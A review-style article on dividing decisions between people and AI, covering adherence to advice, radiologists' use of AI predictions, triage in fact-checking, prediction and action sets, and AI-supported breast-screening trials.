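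How much the adjustment matters depends on what people do when they ignore the advice. In one simulation, an operator decides whether to repair an ageing machine or wait. If the operator always waits when ignoring the advice, advice that doesn't account for adherence loses up to 13.3% of the achievable return, though it loses nothing once adherence reaches 0.88. If the operator at least repairs the machine after it breaks, the largest loss is 4.0%.

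A designer can look for advice that people will accept instead of planning around low adherence. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe work by Bastani and colleagues (2021), who used reinforcement learning to find "tips", small changes to what people already do, and tested the approach in a controlled experiment. In an invented example, a tip that would improve the result by 3 and that people follow 90% of the time gives an average improvement of 2.7. A complete change of method that would improve the result by 4 but that people follow only 60% of the time gives 2.4. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet object that researchers who study simple or interpretable advice tend to assume people will follow it perfectly.

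Sun and colleagues ran a field study in Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. They changed the recommendations for orders on which workers were more likely than not to overrule the software. Workers then departed from the recommendations 19.3% less, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

### Why a better reader did not help radiologists

A single number can measure adherence to advice such as "use the smaller box", which people either follow or don't. When the advice is a probability, people can also move part of the way towards it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists did this with chest X-rays from 324 past patients.

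The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had only the X-ray. For each finding, radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest specialists provided the reference answers. Some of the radiologists assessed every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget what they had seen.

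The AI agreed with the specialists better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%. But their estimates were on average no closer to the specialists' standard, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. The clinical history, however, reduced the average deviation from the standard by 4.0%.

The zero average conceals gains and losses. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse on average for having more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how radiologists combined it. They fitted a model of the form

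$$L_{\text{with AI}} = 0.88\,L_{\text{own}} + 0.26\,L_{\text{AI}}$$

where $L_{\text{own}}$ is the logarithm of the odds that radiologists gave without the AI, and $L_{\text{AI}}$ measures the strength of the AI's evidence on the same scale. Correct reasoning would give both a weight of one. Radiologists came close to this for their own view but gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

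Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same image. This mistake caused the harm, since underweighting alone would only have made the gains smaller. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist estimates a 60% probability from one image, then sees that the AI estimates 40%. If the AI usually gives a higher figure for images that look like this, its 40% is a reason to lower the estimate. But a radiologist who treats it as independent compares it with the 20% rate among all patients and counts it as further evidence of disease. At full weight, this would raise the estimate from 60% to 80%. At a weight of 0.26, it raises it to about 66%.

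Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how a radiologist who made this mistake would move, compared with correct reasoning:

| Expected move | Share of readings | Measured effect of AI on deviation from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three effects add up to about 0.002, which is negligible beside an average deviation of 0.22.

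Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI, a radiologist without the prediction, or a radiologist who sees it should decide. They set the cost of a reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a clouding of the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take part in up to 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction.

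This conclusion depends on radiologists making mistakes when they combine the evidence. If they combined it correctly, the best design would give them the AI's prediction on every case they took, so training might change the conclusion. Results also varied around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI's predictions.

No hospital used this division, and the radiologists in the experiment didn't read cases that an AI had selected. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such selection could change how difficult radiologists expect the cases to be. Their calculation also covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist usually reports on the whole image.

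### Automating the confident cases

There are far too many ways to combine automation with partial advice for a designer to test them all on people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, predict the results of all of them from one experiment, then check the predictions on new participants.

Suppose an AI gives a probability $p$ that a statement is true, and that its probabilities are accurate on average. If it decides alone, it is right with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. Let $V(p)$ be the probability that a person who sees $p$ classifies the statement correctly. The system should automate the case if

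$$\max\{p,\,1-p\} > V(p)$$

This is the threshold rule without a cap, with $h = 1 - V(p)$ and $m = \min\{p, 1-p\}$. The function $V$ is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning the designer needs to know nothing else about how people think. This requires people's accuracy to depend only on the probability they see, not on which other cases the system automates or how it words its advice.

To estimate $V$, the researchers asked 1,501 people to check 30 statements each from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's assessment and could search the web, while GPT-4o had no internet access. Participants did worse than the AI when it put the probability that a statement was true below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the best design automates those statements and sends the rest to people. When the AI put the probability at 0.5 and could only guess, people were right 62% of the time.

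The researchers then tested five designs on another group, with 40 statements per person:

| Who decides | Is the AI's assessment shown to people? | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, otherwise a person | Yes | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a person | No | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Always a person | Yes | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Always a person | Only as one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
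| Always a person | No | 67.3% | 68.9% |

(The prediction in the third row is simply the accuracy in the earlier experiment, which used the same design. The two designs with automation use slightly different cut-offs.)

The AI alone was right on 73.3% of statements, so having people judge the uncertain ones improved the result. Showing them the AI's assessment of those statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. An uncertain assessment contains little information, and the system had already used the informative ones to decide the other statements automatically. Even a statistical model that optimally combined each person's answer with the AI's assessment reached only 75.3%.

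Advice helped much more when people had to make every decision, adding about 3.5 points. A newsroom that requires a human decision on every statement should therefore show people the AI's assessment. Showing it in three levels worked as well as showing exact probabilities, so the display can be simple.

People in the divided design without AI assessments still got some help. They learned from the system that 57% of the statements they received were true, compared with 65% in the whole database. Someone who knew only the overall figure would have expected too many of their statements to be true.

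The fact-checkers failed to use the AI properly for a different reason from the radiologists. They gave its assessments roughly the right weight but were far too confident in their own judgments. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight given to the AI would raise it by only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This would explain the difference between the two groups, but the experiments also used different tasks and AIs.

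People also put in less effort when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 0.5. In the experiment, this did little harm to their own judgement, except perhaps on the few statements that the AI confidently rated as false.

People without AI help did better than $V$ implied, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also a little easier for people. But the predicted ranking of the main options was correct, and every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result.

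Because $V$ describes people rather than a particular AI, the researchers could estimate what would happen with a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly by itself. The best design would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided everything with Sol's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. With GPT-4o on the same sample, advice is slightly more accurate than full automation (74.1% against 73.3%), so the better model reverses the order.

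These figures are based on the assumption that people respond to a probability from Sol as participants in 2024 responded to one from GPT-4o. The database also contains mistakes. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Few experiments let people hand over the decision itself. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small subset of the more than 100 human-AI experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues had any structured delegation. The paper also cites the meta-analysis as evidence that a human and an AI can fail to do better together even when the AI improves accuracy. Because most of the experiments tested advice, they can show that advice often disappoints, but they provide little evidence about whether division would do better.

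Zhu and colleagues compared the two in a bargaining game. Three players trade coloured chips that are worth different amounts to each of them, and nobody knows what the chips are worth to the others. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the others can accept or decline. Altogether 243 people played three games each, with a different form of help in each game:

- An *adviser* recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
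- A *coach* commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not change or veto it.

All three used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, so the delegate games are an example of division in which people decide whether to delegate before seeing the AI's move.

Each score is the value a group gained from trading, as a share of the most it could have gained. Groups without AI averaged 0.537 in an earlier study. Access to the adviser raised this by 0.006, access to the coach by 0.026, and access to the delegate by 0.084. Only the delegate's gain was statistically significant before correction for the three comparisons ($p = 0.033$). The abstract describes that gain as significant, although it was not after correction ($p = 0.10$).

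When players were asked which they would choose for another game, 44% picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Those who chose the adviser often mentioned keeping control.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference in results to a "human filter". People changed 29.4% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often lowering them than raising them. Only 30.5% of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach, and players kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time. The delegate's moves reached the other players unaltered.

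This explanation doesn't fit all the data. Accepted offers made with AI help created about as much value in adviser games as in delegate games (3.20 against 3.29 per trade), and there were about as many of them (158 and 160). The larger difference was in offers that people made by hand, which created 2.68 per trade in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Adviser games also had good AI offers, so any improvement those offers made to the trading around them may not explain this difference. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger players may have chosen to play by hand when the only alternative was to let the AI make the whole move.

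The adviser and the coach also had less time to help. Each proposal had to be ready within a minute, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond, so players had to read and revise its suggestions in a hurry. The delegate could act at once. A slower game might have been a fairer test of the adviser.

### What people add when they can overrule the machine

One argument for advice is that people have information that the machine lacks. The radiologists used clinical history, for example, and workers in Alibaba's warehouses fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended because they could see that the items would fold. A person who sees every recommendation can use such information on any case, but under division it goes unused on the cases assigned to the machine.

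Even when people know things an algorithm doesn't, letting them override all of its advice can make results worse overall. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode a forecasting tool 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8%. But their overrides raised profitability for products with growing sales, where the tool had little past data, and lowered it for products in decline. This suggests dividing the decisions, with merchants deciding on growing products and the tool on declining ones.

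People can also correct the AI's errors, but only if they recognise them. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's assessment corrected some of its errors but introduced more of their own. When the assessment averaged 0.81, they were right 78% to 79% of the time, while always following it would have been right 81% of the time. When it averaged 0.24, they were right about 73% of the time, while always following it would have been right 76% of the time.

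The expert quiz players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments could check suggestions against the clues, and wrong suggestions rarely misled them. A person who is given only a probability has nothing to check. Advice may therefore work best when people would struggle to find the right answer themselves but can easily recognise it.

Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. If a person wrongly overrules a machine ten times but stops one fatal mistake, letting people ignore its advice may do more good than harm. The radiologist and fact-checking experiments can't settle this, because neither included rare disasters. A designer who cares mainly about such errors would need to test whether people still notice them once approval fatigue sets in.

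Advice also leaves people in charge. The bargaining players' choice of adviser suggests that they value this, although some may have doubted the AI's ability, since the instructions didn't tell them how well it played. Where the law or an organisation's rules require a human decision, division isn't possible, so the choice is between advice and no AI. Judging by the fact-checking figures, advice is clearly the better option in that case.

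### Choosing an expert and what to tell them

A system can also pass a case to a person and decide what information to send with it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, first posted in March 2026, develops a method for making both choices together. The information might be an AI's prediction, a retrieved document or a test result, and the system can always choose to send nothing.

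Suppose a hospital has two doctors, and fetching a patient's history costs as much as two errors per 100 cases. These are the invented costs for one kind of case, in errors per 100:

| | Nothing extra | AI's prediction | Patient's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 10 | 12 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Doctor B | 14 | 13 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

A system that could choose only the doctor would send the case to A. The best choice is to send it to B with the history, even though B is the weaker doctor without it. If B is away, the case should go to A with no extra information, because the AI's prediction makes A perform worse.

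In general, the system picks the expert $j$ and the information $k$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of expert } j \text{ with information } k \mid x\big] + \beta_j + \gamma_k$$

where $\beta_j$ is the expert's fee and $\gamma_k$ is the price of the information. The system has to choose before it sees what the information contains.

Training such a system is harder than the formula suggests. One natural approach multiplies a smooth loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of information, and it can pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has a loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without extra information. But when the smooth losses are exponential, the method in effect rates each expert by $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are that expert's two losses, and prefers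 the lower rating. The first expert gets 0.60 and the second gets 0.40, so the method picks the second, because the first expert's rating includes the 0.90 loss from an option that nobody would use.

Treating every pair of expert and information as a separate option avoids this mistake, but gives noisy estimates when the training records lack some of the information. The new method therefore uses one expert without extra information as a reference, because that expert's result is available for every record. Suppose the reference expert errs on 20% of cases like this one. If another option errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, its overall error is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. Records that lack the extra information still help estimate how often the reference errs.

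In tests on two datasets, one on checking claims with retrieved text and one on buying sensitive information, the method had the lowest average loss at every price when training included all the information. When the budget for information was limited, training on partial records usually gave better results than spending the same budget on complete ones.

The method assumes that once the system has obtained a piece of information, it can show that information to every expert and record how each performs. Software can answer the same question repeatedly with different information, but a doctor who has read a patient's history can't judge the case again as if they hadn't. Agarwal and colleagues needed breaks of at least two weeks to get comparable readings from the same radiologists. A hospital would need similar data for each kind of information it might send.

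## Limiting the human's options instead of dividing the cases

An AI can narrow the options to a shortlist that the person must choose from. The person then doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI, as they would with advice. Instead, the designer has to decide how many options to rule out. A shorter list makes the choice easier but is more likely to omit the right option.

### Choosing an answer from a list

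The idea developed in work on classification. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed giving an expert a *prediction set*, a subset of the possible answers, and requiring the expert to choose from it. They compare this to the automatic systems that already restrict what pilots can do, and add that experts might still need a way to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

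Conformal prediction, mentioned earlier as a way to defer without special training, determines the length of each list:

1. Take $m$ past cases with known answers. For each, subtract the classifier's score for the right answer from 1, so that a larger number means a worse miss.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$. Sort the numbers from smallest to largest and use the one in position $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cut-off.
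3. For a new case, list every answer whose number is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 past cases and $\alpha=0.1$, the cut-off is the 90th number. If that is 0.8, the list includes every answer with a score of at least 20%. A photograph scored 55% dog, 30% cat and 15% bear gets the list "dog, cat", while one scored 95% dog gets only "dog". If new cases resemble the past ones, lists contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average.

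To choose $\alpha$, a designer needs to predict how people will answer from a shorter list. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues assume that removing an answer doesn't change people's relative preferences among the others. If $C_{y'y}$ is how often people answer $y'$ when the truth is $y$, their chance of picking the right answer from a set $S$ that contains it is

$$\frac{C_{yy}}{\sum_{y' \in S} C_{y'y}}$$

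Suppose people label a blurred image of a dog "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 30% and "bear" 10%. Removing "bear" from the options raises their accuracy to 67%, while removing "cat" raises it to 86%.

On a set of small photographs, people working alone were right 94.7% of the time, and three classifiers were right 92.8% to 96.4% of the time. Simulated people choosing from the system's lists of possible answers were right 98.7% to 99.0% of the time. No real person used the lists, and the simulation relied on the same assumption as the system's design. In a harsher test, the simulated people got no help from any list that still included a wrong answer. Even then, they did better with the system than without it, because many lists contained only the right answer, which in effect left the decision to the machine.

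### What happened with real people

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories. In the strict version of the system, people had to choose from the list of categories it gave them. The lenient version added an "Other" button that let them pick any category. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time. People were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one at every competitive list length. The 2025 paper by Straitouri and colleagues cites this line of work as evidence that people with such lists can beat both people alone and the classifier alone.

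Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the advantage of the strict version by comparing how often two kinds of answer occurred in the lenient one. People chose an answer outside a list that lacked the right answer less often than they erred when the list contained it. This comparison overstates the case for requiring people to choose from the list, because some of those errors were choices from the list, which the strict version also allows. The direct comparison of accuracy doesn't depend on this explanation.

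They also found a quick way to choose the list length. With 120 past cases there are 120 possible cut-offs, and testing each one separately would take many answers. They assumed that a person who finds the right answer on a list would also find it on any shorter list that still contains it. One answer then shows what would have happened at many other cut-offs, so about seven answers can give information about all 120. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different list. But on average, people were more accurate with shorter lists that contained the right answer, except on easy photographs.

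A list can also serve as advice, without limiting what the person can choose. In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify objects, emotions in online comments, and names in sentences. Some got no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal lists of varying length, but everyone could choose any answer. People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with three answers in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that a longer list signals. But the conformal lists were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of that signal from the effect of having fewer answers to choose from.

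A prediction set gives people less information than probabilities would. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined, because the set doesn't show how credible each answer is. If people must choose from the set, they don't have to decide whether to go outside it, but they still need a way to choose among its answers.

### When the best list omits the likeliest answer

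Conformal prediction adds answers to the list in order of the classifier's scores. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best list may not follow this order. Suppose a patient has disease 1 with probability 40%, disease 2 with 35% and disease 3 with 25%. If the patient has disease 1, the doctor picks each of the three equally often. If the patient has disease 2 or 3, the doctor is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks disease 1.

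| List | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 1, 2 | 41% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 49% |
| 2, 3 | 60% |

The doctor never confuses diseases 2 and 3, so once disease 1 is removed, the doctor always chooses correctly between them. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list, or even one reasonably close to it, is NP-hard in general. Their practical method adds answers one at a time according to how much each would raise the doctor's estimated accuracy. By that estimate, its lists are never worse than conformal lists that follow the classifier's ranking.

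Out of 100 patients, the best list in this example corrects the doctor on 24, but it omits the right diagnosis for 13 whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies such forced errors. If shortening a list never makes a right answer that remains on it harder to find, a list can cause this harm only by omitting the right answer. A designer can therefore estimate how often it happens from answers that people gave without lists. The paper's method keeps this rate below a chosen limit, but tests on answers from two studies showed a trade-off between reducing harm and increasing accuracy. A hospital might accept lower accuracy to avoid putting doctors in the hard position of knowing the right diagnosis but being unable to enter it.

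### From answers to actions

In a chain of decisions, the list contains actions and is called an *action set*. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, wanted to let doctors consider side effects or cost when choosing among treatments with nearly equal results. They built such lists using data from a trial of depression treatments. For one group of patients, the list had one treatment when the allowed loss was 1% of the best achievable result, two at 1.5% and four at 2%.

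They also tested lists with people in a game where players look for web pages that contain a target word. The computer highlighted words from its list, but this was only advice, since players could click on other words. For three of the four reported words, players with highlights found more pages than either the computer or unaided players. For "marriage", they found 2.63, compared with 1.88 for the computer and 1.94 for unaided players. For the fourth word, the computer did worse than people, and its hints made no clear difference.

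Allowed losses can add up over a chain. Suppose a treatment plan has five decisions, the best plan is worth 100, and each list includes any action that would cost up to 5 if every later choice were ideal. A doctor who takes the costliest allowed action each time loses 25. To prevent this, a designer can work backwards and assume the worst allowed choice at every later step. If $A(s)$ is the action set in state $s$, the highest expected cost that a person can incur is

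$$w_t(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \Big( c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, w_{t+1}(s') \Big)$$

The switching policies took a minimum at this step because the planner made the choice. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) developed a way to learn lists based on this worst case without a model of the environment. They also object to using the same fixed margin in every state, because a loss of 5 matters little to a patient whose best outcome is worth 90 but halves the prospects of one whose best is worth 10. They therefore set the margin as a percentage of the best achievable value.

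### How the AI picks the action set

Straitouri and colleagues' 2025 system drops the worst-case guarantee and adjusts the lists to how well people do with them on average. They tested it in a game in which a player fights a forest fire by putting out one burning tile at a time. Suppose four tiles, A to D, are burning. The agent expects the fire to spread to 20 more tiles if the player puts out A, 22 for B, 26 for C and 40 for D. (These numbers are invented.) The system then works as follows:

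1. The agent scores each action by its expected future reward. Here the scores are −20, −22, −26 and −40.
2. The system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled score is $\tilde q(s,a) = (q - q_{\min})/(q_{\max} - q_{\min})$.
3. It draws a small random boost $W$ and adds it to every score except the highest.
4. It keeps the best action $a^*$ and every other action for which $\tilde q(s,a) + W \ge \tilde q(s,a^*) - \varepsilon$.
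5. The person chooses from the actions that remain.

Without the boost, two values of $\varepsilon$ give these lists:

| Tile | Expected spread | Rescaled score | $\varepsilon = 0.15$ | $\varepsilon = 0.35$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.0 | Kept | Kept |
| B | 22 | 0.9 | Kept | Kept |
| C | 26 | 0.7 | Removed | Kept |
| D | 40 | 0.0 | Removed | Removed |

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ only A would remain, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the player could choose any tile, so $\varepsilon$ sets how much the person decides.

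If the designer rescales each state separately, as here, the lists do not reflect how much is at stake. Expected spreads of 20.0, 20.2, 20.6 and 22.0 would give the same rescaled scores and the same lists, although the choice would hardly matter. The scores are also calculated on the assumption that the agent will make all the later choices, which is what lets losses add up.

### Searching for the best ε

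Without the boost, tile B would join the list at exactly $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and players' results could jump at that point. The boost makes the change gradual. Its size is the absolute value of a normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ (0.01 in the experiment), so tile B is on the list about 5% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.08$, 32% of the time at 0.09, and always at 0.10 or above.

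Straitouri and colleagues prove that a small change in $\varepsilon$ can change the probabilities of the different lists only slightly, however many actions there are. The average total reward $v$ therefore changes smoothly too:

$$|v(\varepsilon) - v(\varepsilon')| \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{\pi}} \cdot \frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot |\varepsilon - \varepsilon'|$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because the lists can differ at every step, and each difference can affect all later steps.

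Smoothness means that a result at one value of $\varepsilon$ is informative about the values near it. If $v$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of $\varepsilon$, no value in an interval of length $\ell$ can beat the midpoint by more than $L\ell/2$. The search uses this to discard whole intervals:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 in half, and have people play some games at the midpoint of each half.
2. Discard an interval if its average result is more than $(2+L/2)\,\ell$ below the best. The extra $2\ell$ allows for luck.
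3. Halve the remaining intervals and repeat, with more games at each midpoint.

The search thus uses most of its games to test values near the best ones. In replays of the recorded games, it came closer to the best $\varepsilon$ than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over 100 intervals.

The theory supports the method less strongly than the replays do. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the proven value of $L$ is at least 1.6 million, on a board where nobody can lose more than 100 tiles. A search with that value would discard nothing for many rounds, so the researchers used 150. They also quadrupled the number of games per midpoint in each round, and at that rate the proof's limit on the chance of failure is above 100%. One run they show had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played. A replay can reach that number by reusing games, which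 an organisation searching with live staff couldn't do.

### The wildfire game

The board was a forest of 10 by 10 tiles. Each turn, fire could spread from a burning tile to its healthy neighbours, more easily where there were more trees. A tile that nobody put out burned for three turns. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end. The system faded the tiles that a player wasn't allowed to choose. The AI was a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games without a human partner.

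The 1,600 participants played 10 games each, for a total of 16,000 games, with 400 at each value of $\varepsilon$. At the best value, around 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than that of the AI alone. The reward in this game is the number of lost tiles with a minus sign, so for every 100 tiles that unaided people lost, the AI lost about 72 and people with the best lists lost about 70.

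Full automation therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement over unaided people. The remaining advantage over the AI alone was statistically significant ($p = 0.01$), but the best $\varepsilon$ was chosen on the same games used to measure that advantage, which tends to inflate the estimate. The AI also had access to the full state of the board, so players had no private information to add. They probably made up for mistakes in the AI's training, and a better-trained AI might leave them nothing to correct. The gain could be larger in a hospital or a real fire, where people often have information that the system lacks.

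Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that one toy game is weak evidence about other tasks. The experiment also can't show whether narrowing the options works better than advice or triage, because no group could choose the faded tiles and none handed whole turns to the AI. The comparison of strict and lenient lists gives evidence about advice, but only for labelling photographs.

All players at a given setting also had the same $\varepsilon$, whatever their skill. In the 2022 simulations, more accurate people did best with longer lists. An $\varepsilon$ that suits the average player probably restricts strong players too much and weak ones too little.

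### Triage as a special case

If $\varepsilon$ could differ between states, action sets would include triage, because a one-action list leaves the decision to the machine and a full list leaves it to the human. Ignoring the random boost, a designer could reproduce any triage policy $d$ by setting

$$\varepsilon(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d(s) = M \\ 1 & \text{if } d(s) = H \end{cases}$$

The best choice of $\varepsilon(s)$ can't do worse than the best triage policy for the same machine, as long as people act the same way under both. It may do better by using lists of intermediate length. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues note the same link to triage for prediction sets, where the best lists sometimes contain either one answer or all of them.

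A single $\varepsilon$ can't do this. It leaves the human only one action when the agent scores that action far above the others, and several when the scores are close, so the human's control depends on how confident the agent is. For example, an AI driver might be sure of the wrong lane at some roadworks but rate all three lanes of an open motorway about equally. The person could then choose freely on the motorway, where the choice hardly matters, but would have to take the wrong lane at the roadworks.

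Straitouri and colleagues suggest varying $\varepsilon$ by state but didn't test it. Like the threshold rule, this would require knowing where people do better than the machine, but it would also require knowing how well they do with each length of list. There would be many values to learn, and each game passes through only a few states.

Even with the right values, action sets wouldn't save people's time the way triage does. A person has to act in every state, including those where the set contains only one action, unless the designer automates those single-action states.

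## Divided work in breast screening and driverless taxis

Breast screening nearly meets the conditions that the threshold rule assumes. One woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, doesn't affect the next one, most mammograms show no cancer, and many countries are short of radiologists to read them. Driverless taxis are a harder case, because each driving decision depends on earlier ones and any help has to arrive while the car is on the road.

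### Two readers, one reader or none

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. If software identifies the low-risk mammograms, a programme can have just one radiologist read them, or none. Having none is triage in the full sense, because the software then decides alone on those exams. If one radiologist still reads them, a person decides about every woman, and the software only sets how much human effort each exam gets, as in Raghu and colleagues' budget.

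In Sweden's MASAI trial, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, at least one radiologist read every exam. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Software gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each score. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and they read the images before switching on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam without AI.

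| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women. The increase in recalls was small enough to be chance.

Interval cancers are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They were the trial's main outcome because a system that missed dangerous cancers would lead to more of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a rate 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse, and it did. It didn't establish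 a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference as one.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of the rise came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer cancers afterwards. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Many of the extra ones would therefore have surfaced at a later screening round, or never. Finding a cancer earlier is useful, but finding one that would never have surfaced leads to needless treatment. The details are fairly reassuring, because Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that low-grade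 cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the triage from that of the marks, because the AI group got both. This matters because in the experiment described earlier, an AI's predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. Marks that show where to look may help more than a probability alone, or the instruction about the top 1% may have kept readers from dismissing the AI's best finds. The trial used one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

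A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026), went further. Its AI strategy removed both readers from exams that the same software classified as low risk. These exams were counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women had the standard double reading in parallel, so nobody depended on the software alone.

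Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower under the AI strategy, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about one in MASAI. The recall rate therefore failed the trial's test for being no worse than under standard reading. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports that it passed, but the trial's abstract contradicts this. The increases came from ordinary mammograms. Detection and recall rates stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays.

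In Germany's national programme, two radiologists still read every exam. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women and reports that radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI support, without recalling more women. It is the best evidence from routine practice, but the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the exams they read with it may have differed from the others.

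| | Readers for low-risk exams | Readers for high-risk exams | Change in readings | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | One | Two | −44% | +29% |
| Spain | None | Two | −64% | +15% |
| Germany | Two | Two | None intended | +18% |

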